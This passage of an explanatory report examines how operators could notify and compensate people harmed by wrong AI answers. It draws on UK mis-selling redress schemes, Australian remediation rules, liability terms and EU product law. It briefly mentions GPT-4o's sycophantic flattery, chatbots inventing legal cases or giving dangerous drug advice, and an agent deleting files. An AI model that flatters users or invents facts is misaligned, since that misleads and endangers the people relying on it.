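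Many people will ignore a notice, as they do after data breaches and in financial redress schemes, which weakens the case for relying on notices alone. But a warning still protects the people who act on it, even if only a third do. Frequent trivial notices are a bigger problem, because people who receive them learn to ignore the important ones. The duty to notify should therefore cover only serious harm, or losses large enough to be worth claiming. An operator can correct smaller errors with a message inside the product.

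Notifying users can also compromise their privacy. The operator must search private conversations to find the people to notify, and an email about HIV medicine could reveal an illness to anyone who shares the inbox. The email should therefore say only that an important correction is waiting in the user's account. A duty to notify also should not force operators to collect names from anonymous users. Similarly, Article 11 of the GDPR does not require an organisation to collect identifying data merely to comply with the regulation.

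The objection that a duty would discourage candour is harder to answer. If finding an error means writing to 20,000 potential claimants, a company has a reason not to look. Regulators reduce this problem by keeping incident reports confidential, as Illinois does, and the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A notice to users can't be confidential, but a law could stop courts from treating it as an admission of liability. The duty could also cover errors that an operator should have found, as Australia's does when a firm is reckless. That would weaken ignorance as a defence, but a court would have to decide how hard the company should have looked. Companies that searched diligently would also still find more errors to disclose.

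There is no good evidence yet on how AI companies would respond. The argument is strong enough to justify a narrow duty covering specific, serious errors that the operator knows about and recipients can still act on. It is weaker for a diffuse fault such as GPT-4o's flattery, because every user may have received a little of it and few could tell which answers to distrust. For a fault like that, a prominent announcement inside the product would be more proportionate, with individual messages to people whose conversations suggest an immediate danger.

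### What a useful notice contains

Existing laws offer good models for wording these notices. California's breach law requires plain headings such as "What Happened" and "What You Can Do". EU medical device law forbids a field safety notice from understating the risk. The EU's product safety rules require companies to avoid words such as "voluntary" and "precautionary" in recall notices, because they make a danger sound smaller than it is.

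A notice about a wrong AI answer also needs something that breach notices do not, namely the right answer. As the research on corrections suggests, this matters more than explaining how the mistake came about. In the warfarin case, the message could read:

> On 4 May our assistant told you it was safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin. This was wrong. Taking them together can cause serious bleeding. Keep taking your warfarin. If you have taken ibuprofen, do not take any more, and call your doctor or pharmacist today. Get emergency help if you have black stools, blood in your urine or a sudden severe headache. If you passed this advice on to anyone, please tell them too. We have kept a copy of the original conversation in case you need it, and you can read it below. If you think the advice harmed you, contact us at the number below to report it or ask about compensation.

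The message quotes the error before correcting it, so that readers can recognise the conversation. It puts the urgent action before any apology or explanation of the software, which can come later or on a separate page. Asking readers to pass the message on is the only way to reach a husband or neighbour who never used the chatbot. If the conversation is saved, users will not have to prove later what the assistant told them.

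Some people will think an unexpected email about their health is a scam, especially if it asks them to click a link. The email should instead tell them to open the app, where the same message should appear. If the operator knows that someone is likely to be in immediate danger, it should phone them if it can.

The operator should also send the notice before it knows everything. Article 73 lets companies give authorities an incomplete report first and complete it later, and users need early information even more than authorities do. The operator can first write to everyone who asked about both drugs and say clearly that it is still checking who received the wrong answer. It can tell each person what it found in a second message. People who received the right answer should hear that as well, or they may keep distrusting good advice.

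## How redress schemes for financial mis-selling work

After people are notified that they may have lost money, someone still has to decide who qualifies for repayment, how much each person lost and who has to prove it. Financial companies have made these decisions for millions of customers at a time, usually after mis-selling.

A firm mis-sells a product when it recommends something unsuitable, misstates or leaves out facts the customer needed, or hides its own interest in the sale. The product may still work as the contract says. Customers often can't tell anything went wrong, because they don't know what a fair sale looks like.

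### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) was meant to cover a borrower's repayments if they fell ill, had an accident or lost their job. UK lenders sold about 64 million policies, most of them between 1990 and 2010. Some buyers did not know they had a policy, and others believed they had to take one to get the loan. Many self-employed people bought unemployment cover that they could never have claimed on.

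Citizens Advice, a charity, complained to the competition authority about payment protection insurance (PPI) in 2005. The financial regulator at the time issued rules in 2010 on how firms must judge PPI complaints. The banks challenged the rules in court and lost in April 2011, and large payments began soon afterwards. Firms repaid more than £38 billion in total, and Lloyds Banking Group paid well over a third of that.

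The rules required a firm to presume that a customer it had misled would not have bought the policy, unless the evidence suggested otherwise. The firm refunded the premiums and any loan interest charged on them, and added simple interest at 8% a year for the time the customer had been without the money. When the evidence suggested that the customer would have bought a cheaper monthly policy instead of one paid for upfront, the firm could assume that the cheaper policy would have cost £9 a month for every £100 of monthly cover, and refund the difference. That figure must have been wrong for many customers, but it saved firms from arguing about each one.

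A second kind of claim came from the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling in *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance*. Susan Plevin's lender had not told her that 71.8% of her premium was commission, and the court held that this made their relationship unfair. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), by then the regulator, told firms to refund the part of any commission that exceeded half the premium, even if the policy had suited the customer.

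Most customers had to complain to get anything, so claims companies made a business of complaining for them in return for a share of the payout. Customers could do this themselves for free. The UK's National Audit Office estimated in *Financial services mis-selling: regulation and redress* (2016) that the companies took £3.8 billion to £5 billion of the £22.2 billion paid between April 2011 and November 2015, or 17% to 23%. Some also submitted complaints for people who had never held a policy. Parliament capped the companies' PPI fees at 20% plus tax in 2018, after most of the money had been paid. Still, their advertising surely reached people who would have thrown away a letter from their bank.

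The FCA set a final deadline of 29 August 2019 for claims and made 18 firms pay for a two-year advertising campaign, which cost about £42 million. Lloyds reported that weekly enquiries rose from about 190,000 earlier that summer to between 600,000 and 800,000 in August, and it had to set aside another £1.8 billion. A deadline prompts people who have put off claiming for years and lets firms close their books, but it can shut out people who learn of the problem too late.

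### Hidden commission on car loans

Firms paid PPI redress mainly in response to complaints. The UK has rarely used a formal redress scheme, in which the regulator makes every firm in an industry apply the same rules to its past sales. The law firm HSF Kramer counts only two before the current one, for the Arch Cru investment funds and for transfers out of the British Steel pension scheme.

The current redress scheme concerns car loans. Buyers usually arrange a loan through the dealer, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could set the customer's interest rate and earned more by setting it higher. According to Consumer Voice's *Statement of Facts and Grounds* (2026), a legal filing by a consumer group, the FCA found in 2019 that one common version could cost a customer about £1,100 in extra interest on a typical £10,000 loan.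 About 61% of car loans made between April 2007 and January 2021 involved such an arrangement.

The FCA banned these arrangements in January 2021. Like a rollback, the ban protected later buyers but returned nothing to earlier ones. The FCA opened its review of past loans three years later. In August 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Johnson v FirstRand Bank* that one lender's relationship with its customer had been unfair. The regulator confirmed a compensation scheme on 30 March 2026. The table sets out the scheme's parts as FCA (2026) described them, before legal challenges delayed it.

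| Part | What it settles | Car finance scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Why separate complaints are not enough | Widespread failure to disclose commission, after the *Johnson* ruling |
| Scope | Which sales lenders must look at | Loans from 6 April 2007 to 1 November 2024 on which the lender owed the broker commission |
| Eligibility | Who counts as wronged | Customers not told of a discretionary commission, a high commission or a tie between broker and lender |
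| Finding customers | Who searches, and where | Lenders search their records and write to complainants and to others who may be owed money |
| Joining | Whether customers must act | People who have not complained get six months to opt in |
| Calculation | How much each person gets | Usually the average of the commission and an estimated loss, plus interest |
| Offer | When customers hear | Complainants hear within three months of the end of a preparation period |
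| Appeal | Who checks the lender | The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes free of charge for customers |
| Deadline | When claims close | 31 August 2027 for people whose lender has not contacted them |
| Funding | Who pays | The lenders pay both the compensation and the running costs |

Several of these choices trade accuracy for speed. A commission counts as high if it was at least 39% of the total cost of credit and at least 10% of the loan, so a customer whose commission was 38% of the cost of credit may get nothing unless another unfair arrangement applied. Commissions of up to £120 before April 2014, or £150 from then on, are too small to count. The scheme also excludes loans larger than 99.5% of those made that year, and those customers have to complain individually.

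The scheme also has to reach borrowers whom lenders can no longer contact, since someone who bought a car in 2008 may have moved several times. The FCA's 2025 proposal included an advertising campaign for borrowers whose lender no longer had their details, and help for those who could not remember which lender they had used.

Claims companies also returned, and they can take more than 30% of a payout, or about £250 of the average one, according to the FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026). The regulator says it has had 800 misleading advertisements removed or changed, and that more than 28,000 people have been able to leave their contracts without paying.

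### Checking the scheme's figures

The FCA expects 12.1 million loans to qualify, with an average payment of £829. If every eligible customer took part, lenders would owe about £10.03 billion. The regulator expects them to pay £7.5 billion, or 74.8% of that, which is consistent with its stated assumption that 75% of eligible customers will take part.

The total cost depends heavily on take-up, which is still a forecast. In its October 2025 consultation, the FCA had assumed 85%. According to City AM's *FCA orders lenders to pay £11bn in motor finance compensation*, it based this on earlier schemes and on consumer research in which 14% of past and current borrowers did not intend to claim. At 85%, the final scheme would cost about £8.5 billion. At 75%, lenders would keep roughly £2.5 billion that customers could have claimed.

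Running the scheme is expected to cost another £1.6 billion, bringing the total to £9.1 billion. The running costs come to 21p for each pound that reaches a customer, or about £176 for each loan on which a lender pays. The FCA estimates that handling the same complaints one by one would cost lenders over £6 billion more. Dropping the letters to customers who were owed nothing, along with recorded delivery, helped cut the running costs by more than 40% from the original plan.

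### How the car scheme calculates a payment

For about 90,000 customers whose cases closely resemble *Johnson*, the lender repays the whole commission plus interest. Everyone else gets the average of the commission and an estimated loss. To estimate the loss, the lender reduces the loan's annual percentage rate (APR) by 17%, or by 21% if the loan began before April 2014, and works out how much less the customer would have paid.

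Suppose a woman borrowed £10,000 over four years at an APR of 10%, and the dealer received £650 under a discretionary arrangement that nobody mentioned to her. Taking 17% off her rate gives 8.3%. At that rate her monthly payment would have been £244.13 instead of £251.56, so over 48 months she overpaid an estimated £357. She receives the average of that loss and the £650 commission, about £503, plus interest at one percentage point above the Bank of England's base rate, with a minimum of 3% in any year. If the interest rate averages 4% over seven years, she gets another £141.

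A cap reduces the payment in about one in three of these cases. One cap is 90% of the commission plus interest, so most customers receive less than those whom lenders treated worst. Another is based on how what the customer paid compared with the cheapest loans then on the market. About 64,000 borrowers who already had one of those loans get nothing.

The 17% comes from a comparison of loans made between 2017 and 2021. Lenders told the FCA that they had little data from before 2014, so the FCA had no equivalent estimate for the older loans. It chose 21% because that is about midway between 17% and 26%, the reduction that would on average give back the whole commission. A briefing for analysts by the FCA (2026) shows why the older loans needed a larger figure. Before April 2014, the average APR was 13.6% with a discretionary commission and 8.3% without one. On later loans, the averages were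 much closer, at 10.5% and 9.1%. These averages suggest that 21% is more a compromise than a measurement, though they also reflect differences between borrowers and so don't directly measure the harm done.

### The legal challenges

Three lenders and the consumer group Consumer Voice have challenged the scheme in the Upper Tribunal, the court that reviews such rules. The lenders say it pays too much, and Consumer Voice says it pays too little.

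Mercedes-Benz Financial Services (2026) argues that the FCA had no power to cover loans made before April 2014, because a different body licensed lenders then. The FCA had anticipated this argument and split the rules into two schemes, one for loans made before that date and one for later loans, so that a defeat over the older loans need not delay payment on the newer ones.

Mercedes-Benz Financial Services also objects to the scheme's presumptions. Customers normally have six years to sue, and longer if a lender deliberately concealed something. In court the customer has to prove the concealment, but under the scheme the lender has to disprove it. The company also says that the FCA assumed losses without evidence that they occurred at "captive" lenders, which belong to a car maker and mostly finance its cars, and that the standard APR reduction could overcompensate those lenders' customers.

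The law allows a scheme only where customers may have suffered losses that a court would compensate. The FCA says its presumptions are a practical way to identify these losses after years of poor disclosure. The lenders say the presumptions create entitlements that no court would recognise. Both views have some merit. A scheme would be pointless if 12 million customers each had to prove what a dealer had concealed in 2009. But a presumption that a firm can hardly ever rebut comes close to a new right to compensation.

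Consumer Voice challenges the amounts. It says the FCA had no adequate basis for its two flat reductions, was wrong to limit full repayment of commission to cases so close to *Johnson*, gave too little weight to protecting consumers and set interest too low. It estimates that paying 8% simple interest would add at least £4.6 billion, and that repaying the full commission as well would add £10.1 billion. For the borrower in the example, interest at 8% would be £282 instead of £141.

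In early July 2026 the Tribunal suspended parts of the scheme on terms that the FCA and all four challengers had agreed. According to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended* (2026), lenders don't have to calculate or pay compensation until the case ends. They must keep identifying loans and gathering data. They must also still tell most complainants who are owed nothing that they won't be compensated, so those complainants will get an answer before people who are owed money.

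The Tribunal will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027. Law360's *FCA Motor Finance Scheme Dispute Delayed To February 2027* attributes the date to the need for expert evidence and for the FCA to disclose more of its calculations. The FCA expects payments to start in 2027 if it wins and nobody appeals, while MoneySavingExpert's *Barclays to offer EARLY car finance mis-selling payouts* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the earliest likely date.

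Stephenson Harwood's *What next for the FCA's Motor Finance Compensation Scheme?* (2026) explains that if the FCA loses, the Tribunal can strike out rules but cannot write new ones. A revised scheme could delay payments to 2028 or later. The FCA may instead tell lenders to answer complaints individually, within eight weeks each. The firm also suggests the FCA could have begun with a narrow scheme for cases like *Johnson* and consulted separately on the rest, in which case people with the clearest claims might have been paid by now.

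### Early offers

Some lenders may prefer to settle before the hearing. On 3 November 2026 the FCA said they could, provided their offer at least matches the most the customer could get under the scheme and stays open for at least a month. Wraight (2026) reported in *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final* that 89% of 590 surveyed customers who had complained or were thinking about it wanted the choice.

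An offer of this kind is full and final. The customer keeps the money if the lenders win their case, gets nothing more if Consumer Voice wins, and can't take the offer to the ombudsman. This may suit someone who needs £600 this winter, but it is a worse deal for someone whose loan carried a large commission and who has time to wait. The customer has to decide without knowing how strong either case is.

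Barclays announced offers the same day for some of the customers whose complaints it had acknowledged by 1 October (Barclays, 2026). On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when it calculated the 17% reduction, and asked Barclays to pause the offers (Wraight, 2026, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*). The regulator had found the mistake while preparing its response to the legal challenges (Business Quarter, 2026, *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors*).

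The FCA expects the correction to change the 17% figure by less than one percentage point in either direction, and the average payment by less than £10. That hardly matters to one customer, but even £9 on each of the roughly nine million loans on which it expects lenders to pay would come to more than £80 million. A formula that settles millions of cases repeats any error in all of them, so it is worth paying someone outside the team to rebuild the calculation before the first payment goes out.

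### Australia's remediation guide

Australian firms often have to repair losses without a scheme designed for the specific case. Their regulator, ASIC, sets out nine principles for doing so in its general guide, *Consumer remediation* (RG 277). These include starting promptly, putting enough people and money into the work, returning customers as closely as possible to the position they would otherwise have been in, and making the process easy for them.

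Under the guide, a firm should look back to the date when the failure first caused a loss, even if its surviving records begin later. In Britain, by contrast, much of the argument over car loans is about how far back claims can go.

Looking back that far leaves gaps in the records, which the guide lets firms fill with beneficial assumptions, meaning assumptions that favour the customer. A firm can use one to decide who is included or how much each person lost. For example, it might treat everyone who bought through a certain branch as affected. ASIC expects the firm to base the assumption on evidence, write it down and keep checking that it favours customers. Compensating everyone for the average loss, for instance, would underpay about half of them.

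ASIC had reason to spell this out, having criticised large Australian banks and wealth managers in 2019 for their slow progress in repaying fees for financial advice they had never given. It blamed the delays on poor records, unreasonable methods for deciding who was owed money, and an overly legalistic approach. A firm with missing files could make its customers prove that they had not received the advice, which is very hard to do. With beneficial assumptions, the firm bears the cost of its own poor records.

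Some money can't be returned because the customer has died without traceable heirs, has moved abroad or never cashes the cheque. ASIC does not want the firm to profit from this. The firm should first make real efforts to find the person. If the law allows, it can then pay the money into an official unclaimed-money fund, where the owner can still collect it. Otherwise it should give the money to a charity or another non-profit organisation. Firms need not chase former customers over sums of five dollars or less, but they should give that money away too.

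This rule changes what a firm gains when few customers respond. A British car lender keeps whatever its customers fail to claim, so a letter that prompts more claims costs it money. An Australian firm that follows the guide pays out the same amount whether or not its customers claim, so it has no financial reason to avoid paying them.

### A refund with and without records

Suppose a bank wrongly charged a customer £10 a month for insurance from January 2016 to December 2019, taking the money on the last day of each month. It refunds her in mid-January 2026 with simple interest at 8% a year, the rate used for PPI. Simple interest does not earn interest itself, so the bank can treat all the payments as if she had made them on their average date. The refund is

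$$R = n\,p\,(1 + r\,\bar{t})$$

where *n* is the number of payments, *p* the overcharge in each, *r* the yearly interest rate and *t̄* the average time in years since she paid. Her 48 payments centre on mid-January 2018, eight years before the refund. She gets £480 × (1 + 0.08 × 8), or £787.20.

Suppose the bank has deleted everything from before 2018. It can see 24 payments of £10 and knows she opened her account in January 2014, but it doesn't know when the insurance began. It could refund only those 24 payments, or it could make the beneficial assumption that she paid £10 a month from the day she opened the account.

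| Basis | Payments | Overcharge | Average time | Interest | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 48 | £480 | 8 years | £307.20 | £787.20 |
| Surviving records only | 24 | £240 | 7 years | £134.40 | £374.40 |
| Assumed since account opened | 72 | £720 | 9 years | £518.40 | £1,238.40 |

Relying on the surviving records would underpay her by £412.80, while using the assumption would overpay her by £451.20. The errors are similar in size, but the bank caused the gap in the records.

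Better evidence can shrink the overpayment without any risk to her. If an old price list shows that the bank did not sell this insurance before January 2015, the bank can assume 60 payments instead of 72. The refund falls to £1,008, which is still £220.80 too much. Spending five hours of a clerk's time at £50 an hour to look for the true start date would cost £250, more than the search could save, so the bank should pay her. With 100,000 similar customers, a search could be worthwhile because finding the right database would save over £22 million.

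### How many people answer a letter

A customer who has to opt in must first open the letter, then believe it and reply. *Encouraging consumers to claim redress* (Adams and Hunt, 2013), a trial published by the FCA, tested how much the letter matters. The trial randomly varied what a firm sent to almost 200,000 customers about a failing in its sales process. The variations included a few prominent bullet points at the top, simpler wording, a line saying that a claim would take five minutes, the regulator's logo, the chief executive's signature and a message on the envelope urging people to act quickly. Some customers also got a reminder.

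Only about 1.5% of customers replied to the firm's standard letter. The bullet points raised that by 3.8 percentage points, the largest effect of any single change to the letter, while the logo and the signature did little. When the best features were combined and a reminder was sent, about 12% replied. A better letter therefore costs very little for what it achieves, and every firm should test a few versions on a small group before writing to everyone. But even if all 200,000 people had received the best version, about 176,000 would not have replied.

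American figures are similar. In *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), the US Federal Trade Commission examined 149 settlements of group lawsuits in which consumers had to file a claim to be paid. In the median case, 9% of the people notified filed one. The average weighted by the number of people notified was only 4%, because larger cases tended to have lower rates. The rate was around 10% when the administrator posted a packet with a claim form and about 3% when it sent notice by email. The cases differed in other ways too, so posting every notice would not necessarily triple the response. Still, a company that has only its customers' email addresses should expect very few replies.

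The FCA's forecast of 75% take-up for car loans is far higher than these figures. Its scheme may do better because the average payment is £829, the news has covered the affair for years, many people had complained before the scheme began, and claims companies advertise heavily. But the earlier forecast of 85% rested partly on what people said they intended to do, and people often don't follow through. Actual take-up may be far lower, as it was with credit monitoring after data breaches. If it were 40%, lenders would pay £4 billion instead of £7.5 billion, and about £6 billion would remain unclaimed.

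### When to pay without asking

If a firm's own records show both the wrong and the loss, it can credit the money to the customer's account without the customer having to fill in a form or respond at all. The commission refunds after *Plevin* could have worked this way, because the lender knew how much of each premium had gone on commission. For other PPI claims, the firm had to ask the customer, because its files rarely showed whether a salesman had said that the loan depended on the policy.

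The drawback is that automatic payment also reaches people who lost nothing. Suppose a firm has a list of *N* people, of whom a share *q* really lost an amount *L* each. Paying everyone wastes (1 − *q*)*NL* on the others. If the firm invites claims instead and a share *r* of the harmed people respond, it leaves (1 − *r*)*qNL* of losses unrepaired. Counting a pound of waste as equal to a pound of unrepaired loss, automatic payment is better when

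$$q > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With a response rate of 10%, the firm should pay automatically if more than about 53% of the people on the list lost money. If it could expect 75% to respond, that share would have to be at least 80%. Most people would say that leaving a victim unpaid is worse than paying someone who lost nothing, at least when the firm was at fault. If unrepaired losses count twice as much as undue payments, the threshold at a 10% response rate falls to 36%.

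The formula leaves out the cost of handling claims, and that cost is another reason to pay automatically. An hour of a clerk's time spent checking a £30 claim costs more than the claim is worth. The formula also assumes that only harmed people respond to an invitation, which is probably optimistic, since people claimed for PPI policies that never existed.

Automatic payment can also cause problems. Money sent to an old account may go to a former spouse, and a cheque may go to a former address. A lump sum can reduce someone's welfare benefits. Without a letter or calculation, the customer can't check whether the amount is right, and asking for an overpayment back a year later would cause fresh harm. The firm should send an explanation with the money, allow people to challenge the amount, and write off its own overpayments unless they are very large. It should also leave customers free to claim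 more if they lost more, since they never agreed to a settlement.

The bank whose assistant was wrong about the £500 repayment fee could face either situation. If it kept its logs, it can identify which of the 250 customers who got the wrong answer went on to pay the fee, and credit those 40 without asking them for anything. It may refund one or two who would have repaid anyway, but at £500 each that costs less than disputing their cases.

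If the bank lost the logs, it has only the list of 120 people who paid the fee that month, about 40 of whom paid because of the assistant. Paying all 120 would cost £60,000, of which £40,000 would go to people the assistant never misled. If the bank sent a single letter and 10% responded, only four of the 40 would get their money. Because the list is short, one employee can instead phone all 120 people within a week and ask what the assistant told them.

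## Compensating people harmed by an AI system

A bank can compensate customers misled by its chatbot much as it would after any other mis-selling. Outside finance, people harmed by an AI system rarely receive compensation.

### How often anyone pays

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of cases in which AI and other automated systems caused harm or controversy. Those responsible made a public statement in 541 incidents (51%). Only 15% led to any remedy, a category that includes fines and criminal charges, which pay the victim nothing. Victims received compensation in 65 incidents (6%). AI companies made statements in 489 incidents and paid compensation in 53.

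The researchers identified ten kinds of response by studying 200 incidents in which someone had taken substantial action. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, then read the summary and linked articles for each incident and marked which responses had occurred. When human coders checked 200 incidents, the model was right about the responses 87% of the time. A count as small as 65 is sensitive to such errors. If the model wrongly marked compensation in 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 65 would be mistakes.

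The incidents came mainly from news reports, which favour large lawsuits and famous companies. A quiet refund or a confidential settlement rarely makes the news. The 6% therefore describes publicised incidents, and nobody knows the figure for ordinary errors.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* gives higher figures, with financial or market responses in 12.6% to 15.8% of classified entries, depending on the database. But this category also includes measures such as removing a product from app stores, and the percentages exclude 2,803 articles in which the software found no response. The researchers also used only one article per incident, usually the first, which would seldom mention a settlement reached years later.

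Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, followed 43 disputes over AI systems. They coded seven as ending in compensation or restitution, although they describe one of these as still in progress. They chose the cases for variety, so seven in 43 is not an estimate of how often such disputes end this way in general. People tended to receive compensation or restitution when the harm was well documented and they could trace it to a particular organisation.

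Even then, a remedy could take years. In 2016, an algorithm in Arkansas sharply cut home-care hours for nearly half the people in one programme. The state replaced the algorithm in 2019 and agreed to pay damages in 2023. Idaho promised in a 2017 settlement to replace its formula for home-care budgets, but in March 2025 a court held the responsible department in contempt over the delays and appointed an official to supervise it.

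The largest payment in the study came from Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers at least $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books. The settlement adds $3,000 for each work beyond the first 500,000. American copyright law lets courts award damages within a set range for each work, so the authors did not have to prove how much money they had lost. The pirated files also showed whose books the company had taken. People who act on a chatbot's wrong answer have no similar set range of damages to claim, and there is usually no record of who they are.

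### What usage credits cover

AI companies more often compensate users with extra use of the product. Anthropic, for example, reset its subscribers' usage limits in April 2026 after three faults in Claude Code.

OpenAI did the same in November 2026, after an error in its customers' favour had undercounted most users' consumption during the launch of its GPT-6.2 models. According to The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026), users would reach their limits 40% faster on the Astra model and 25% faster on Sol once OpenAI fixed the error. A user who reaches a limit 40% faster gets about 29% less use (1 − 1/1.4). OpenAI did not charge for the extra usage, and gave Go, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers one usage reset as an apology. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (2026), adds that subscribers could save the reset for later and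 that Business customers got a faster mode free until the end of the year.

These customers had lost only the expectation that the generous limits would last, so a reset was a reasonable response. A reset also suits a fault that wastes usage people have paid for. But OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) define a credit as redeemable for the company's own services, so people cannot use it to pay a bank fee or a hospital bill.

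Lawsuits over subscriptions are just as narrow. *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say* (Konnath, 2026) reports on a proposed class action by customers who say that plans advertised with five and 20 times the usage provided far less. If they win, they could recover money for the missing usage, but not for anything Claude told them.

### What the terms of service allow

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), people use the chatbot's answers at their own risk. The company excludes liability for indirect losses and limits the rest to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the past 12 months. Anthropic, in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), tries to exclude direct losses as well and limits any remaining liability to the greater of $100 or six months' payments. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from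 Anthropic. A free user could recover at most $100 from either.

Anthropic also makes users responsible for actions that Claude takes on their behalf. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the company can argue that the user bears the loss. Businesses get better protection against claims of intellectual property infringement. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI promises, with some exceptions, to cover customers who build on its models if a third party makes such a claim about the output.

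OpenAI requires most disputes to go to a private arbitrator and bars class actions, in which many people sue together. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, and can take individual claims to a small-claims court. But the ban on class actions makes small losses hard to recover. If 10,000 people each lose $80, few will start a case alone, and a lawyer cannot bring one case for them all.

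These limits apply only as far as the law permits. British law, for example, does not let a business exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence, and OpenAI has separate terms for users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The terms also generally do not bind people who never accepted them, such as the co-borrower who paid half of an early repayment fee because of a chatbot's answer to someone else.

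### How well mis-selling schemes fit AI

Several features of financial mis-selling make mass compensation practical. The table compares them for three AI products.

| Feature of mis-selling | AI system that sets loan rates | Paid coding agent | Free chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with each customer | Yes, but not with rejected applicants | Yes, usually with a low liability limit | Terms of use, but no payment |
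| Loss in money | Usually | Usually, as repair work or lost sales | Sometimes, but also illness, grief or a broken friendship |
| Calculable counterfactual | Yes, for loans already made | In part | Rarely |
| Licensed firm | Yes, in most countries | No | No |
| Free ombudsman | Yes, in Britain | No | No |

Compensation works best when a lender has overcharged its borrowers. Suppose a faulty version charged a customer an annual rate of 12% on a £10,000 loan over four years, when the correct rate was 10%. The lender can rerun her application and find that she pays £260.34 a month instead of £251.56, or £421 too much over the whole loan. It can do this for every borrower in a day. Rejected applicants are harder to compensate because their losses differ, since some found a similar loan elsewhere and others gave up the purchase.

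A coding agent's customers can often document what a fault cost them. If the agent wrote a function that undercharged a shop's buyers, the shop has records of its sales and of the hours its programmers spent on repairs. But the shop and the agent's provider can argue for a long time about how to share the loss, because the previous version would also have made some mistakes and the shop's own tests might have caught this one. No regulator imposes a formula for dividing it.

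A company that runs a free chatbot usually knows what the chatbot told a user, but not what the user did next or would have done otherwise. The company could still borrow parts of the financial model, such as appointing an independent adjudicator and agreeing to accept the decisions, or making assumptions in the user's favor where its records are incomplete. Without a regulator, however, the company can abandon the arrangement when it becomes expensive.

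### Negligence and the problem of causation

Someone who is refused compensation may sue for negligence. As in Moffatt's case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and that the defendant's carelessness caused them a loss. Courts recognise a duty to avoid injuring people much more readily than a duty to avoid costing them money. Moffatt recovered money because Air Canada's chatbot gave information about the airline's own fares. A general chatbot that explains the same fares has no such connection with the airline, and its terms include an instruction to check its answers.

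Courts may also hold the person who relied on the AI responsible. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* describes a Utah lawyer whose court filing cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The court ordered him to pay the other side's legal fees and refund his own client. A professional's duty to check the output protects the client, but it leaves the AI company out of the case.

Causation is often the hardest part. In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the fault, which means a probability above 50%. Suppose that *n*₁ exposed users suffer some harm, and that *n*₀ of them would have suffered it anyway. Without further evidence, the probability that the fault harmed any one of them is

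$$P = \frac{n_1 - n_0}{n_1}$$

In the invented QRISK2 example, 300 untreated patients had a heart attack or stroke, 25 of them because of the wrong score. The probability that the error caused any one patient's heart attack or stroke is about 8%, so none of the 300 could win a claim on statistics alone, not even the 25 it harmed. If a fault raised the number of cases from 100 to 250, that probability would be 60%, and all 250 patients could win, including the 100 whom the fault had not harmed.

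British judges faced this problem in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had wrongly told Malcolm Gregg that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because his chance had been below 50% even before the mistake and the majority would not award damages for the lost chance itself.

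Chat logs can provide better evidence than these statistics. If a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, the system says yes, and the user replies "OK, just taken two", a court has good evidence that the answer led the user to take the tablets. Doctors may still disagree about whether the tablets caused a later bleed.

### Product liability in the EU

Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but the claimant must still prove that a product was defective and caused the damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025. If a company substantially modifies an older product through an update, the date of the modification determines whether the directive applies.

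The directive treats software as a product, including software that a company provides over the internet. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data, unless the owner used the data for work at all. A person could therefore claim if an assistant deleted their family photographs, but a company could not claim if an agent deleted its production database. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the £500 repayment fee. Companies cannot use their terms of service to exclude liability under the directive.

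New disclosure rules and presumptions help claimants who cannot see inside a model. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. If the claimant shows a defect and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes causation. A court can also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

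A rollback may become evidence. The directive requires a court to consider safety recalls and similar interventions by the manufacturer when it decides whether a product was defective, but the existence of a better version is not enough to prove a defect. American federal courts generally do not admit a later fix as proof of negligence or a defect, so that companies are not discouraged from making repairs.

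Courts have yet to decide whether a wrong answer alone makes a chatbot defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The new directive's recitals also say that information is not a product. An AI company will argue that its chatbot only supplies information. A claimant can reply that the software that generated the answer was defective, an argument the newspaper's reader could not make. The claimant's argument is stronger, because software that invents dangerous advice does not work as people are entitled to expect.

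The European Commission also proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, then withdrew it in 2025. Purely financial losses therefore remain a matter for contracts, national negligence law and consumer protection.

### American lawsuits over chatbots

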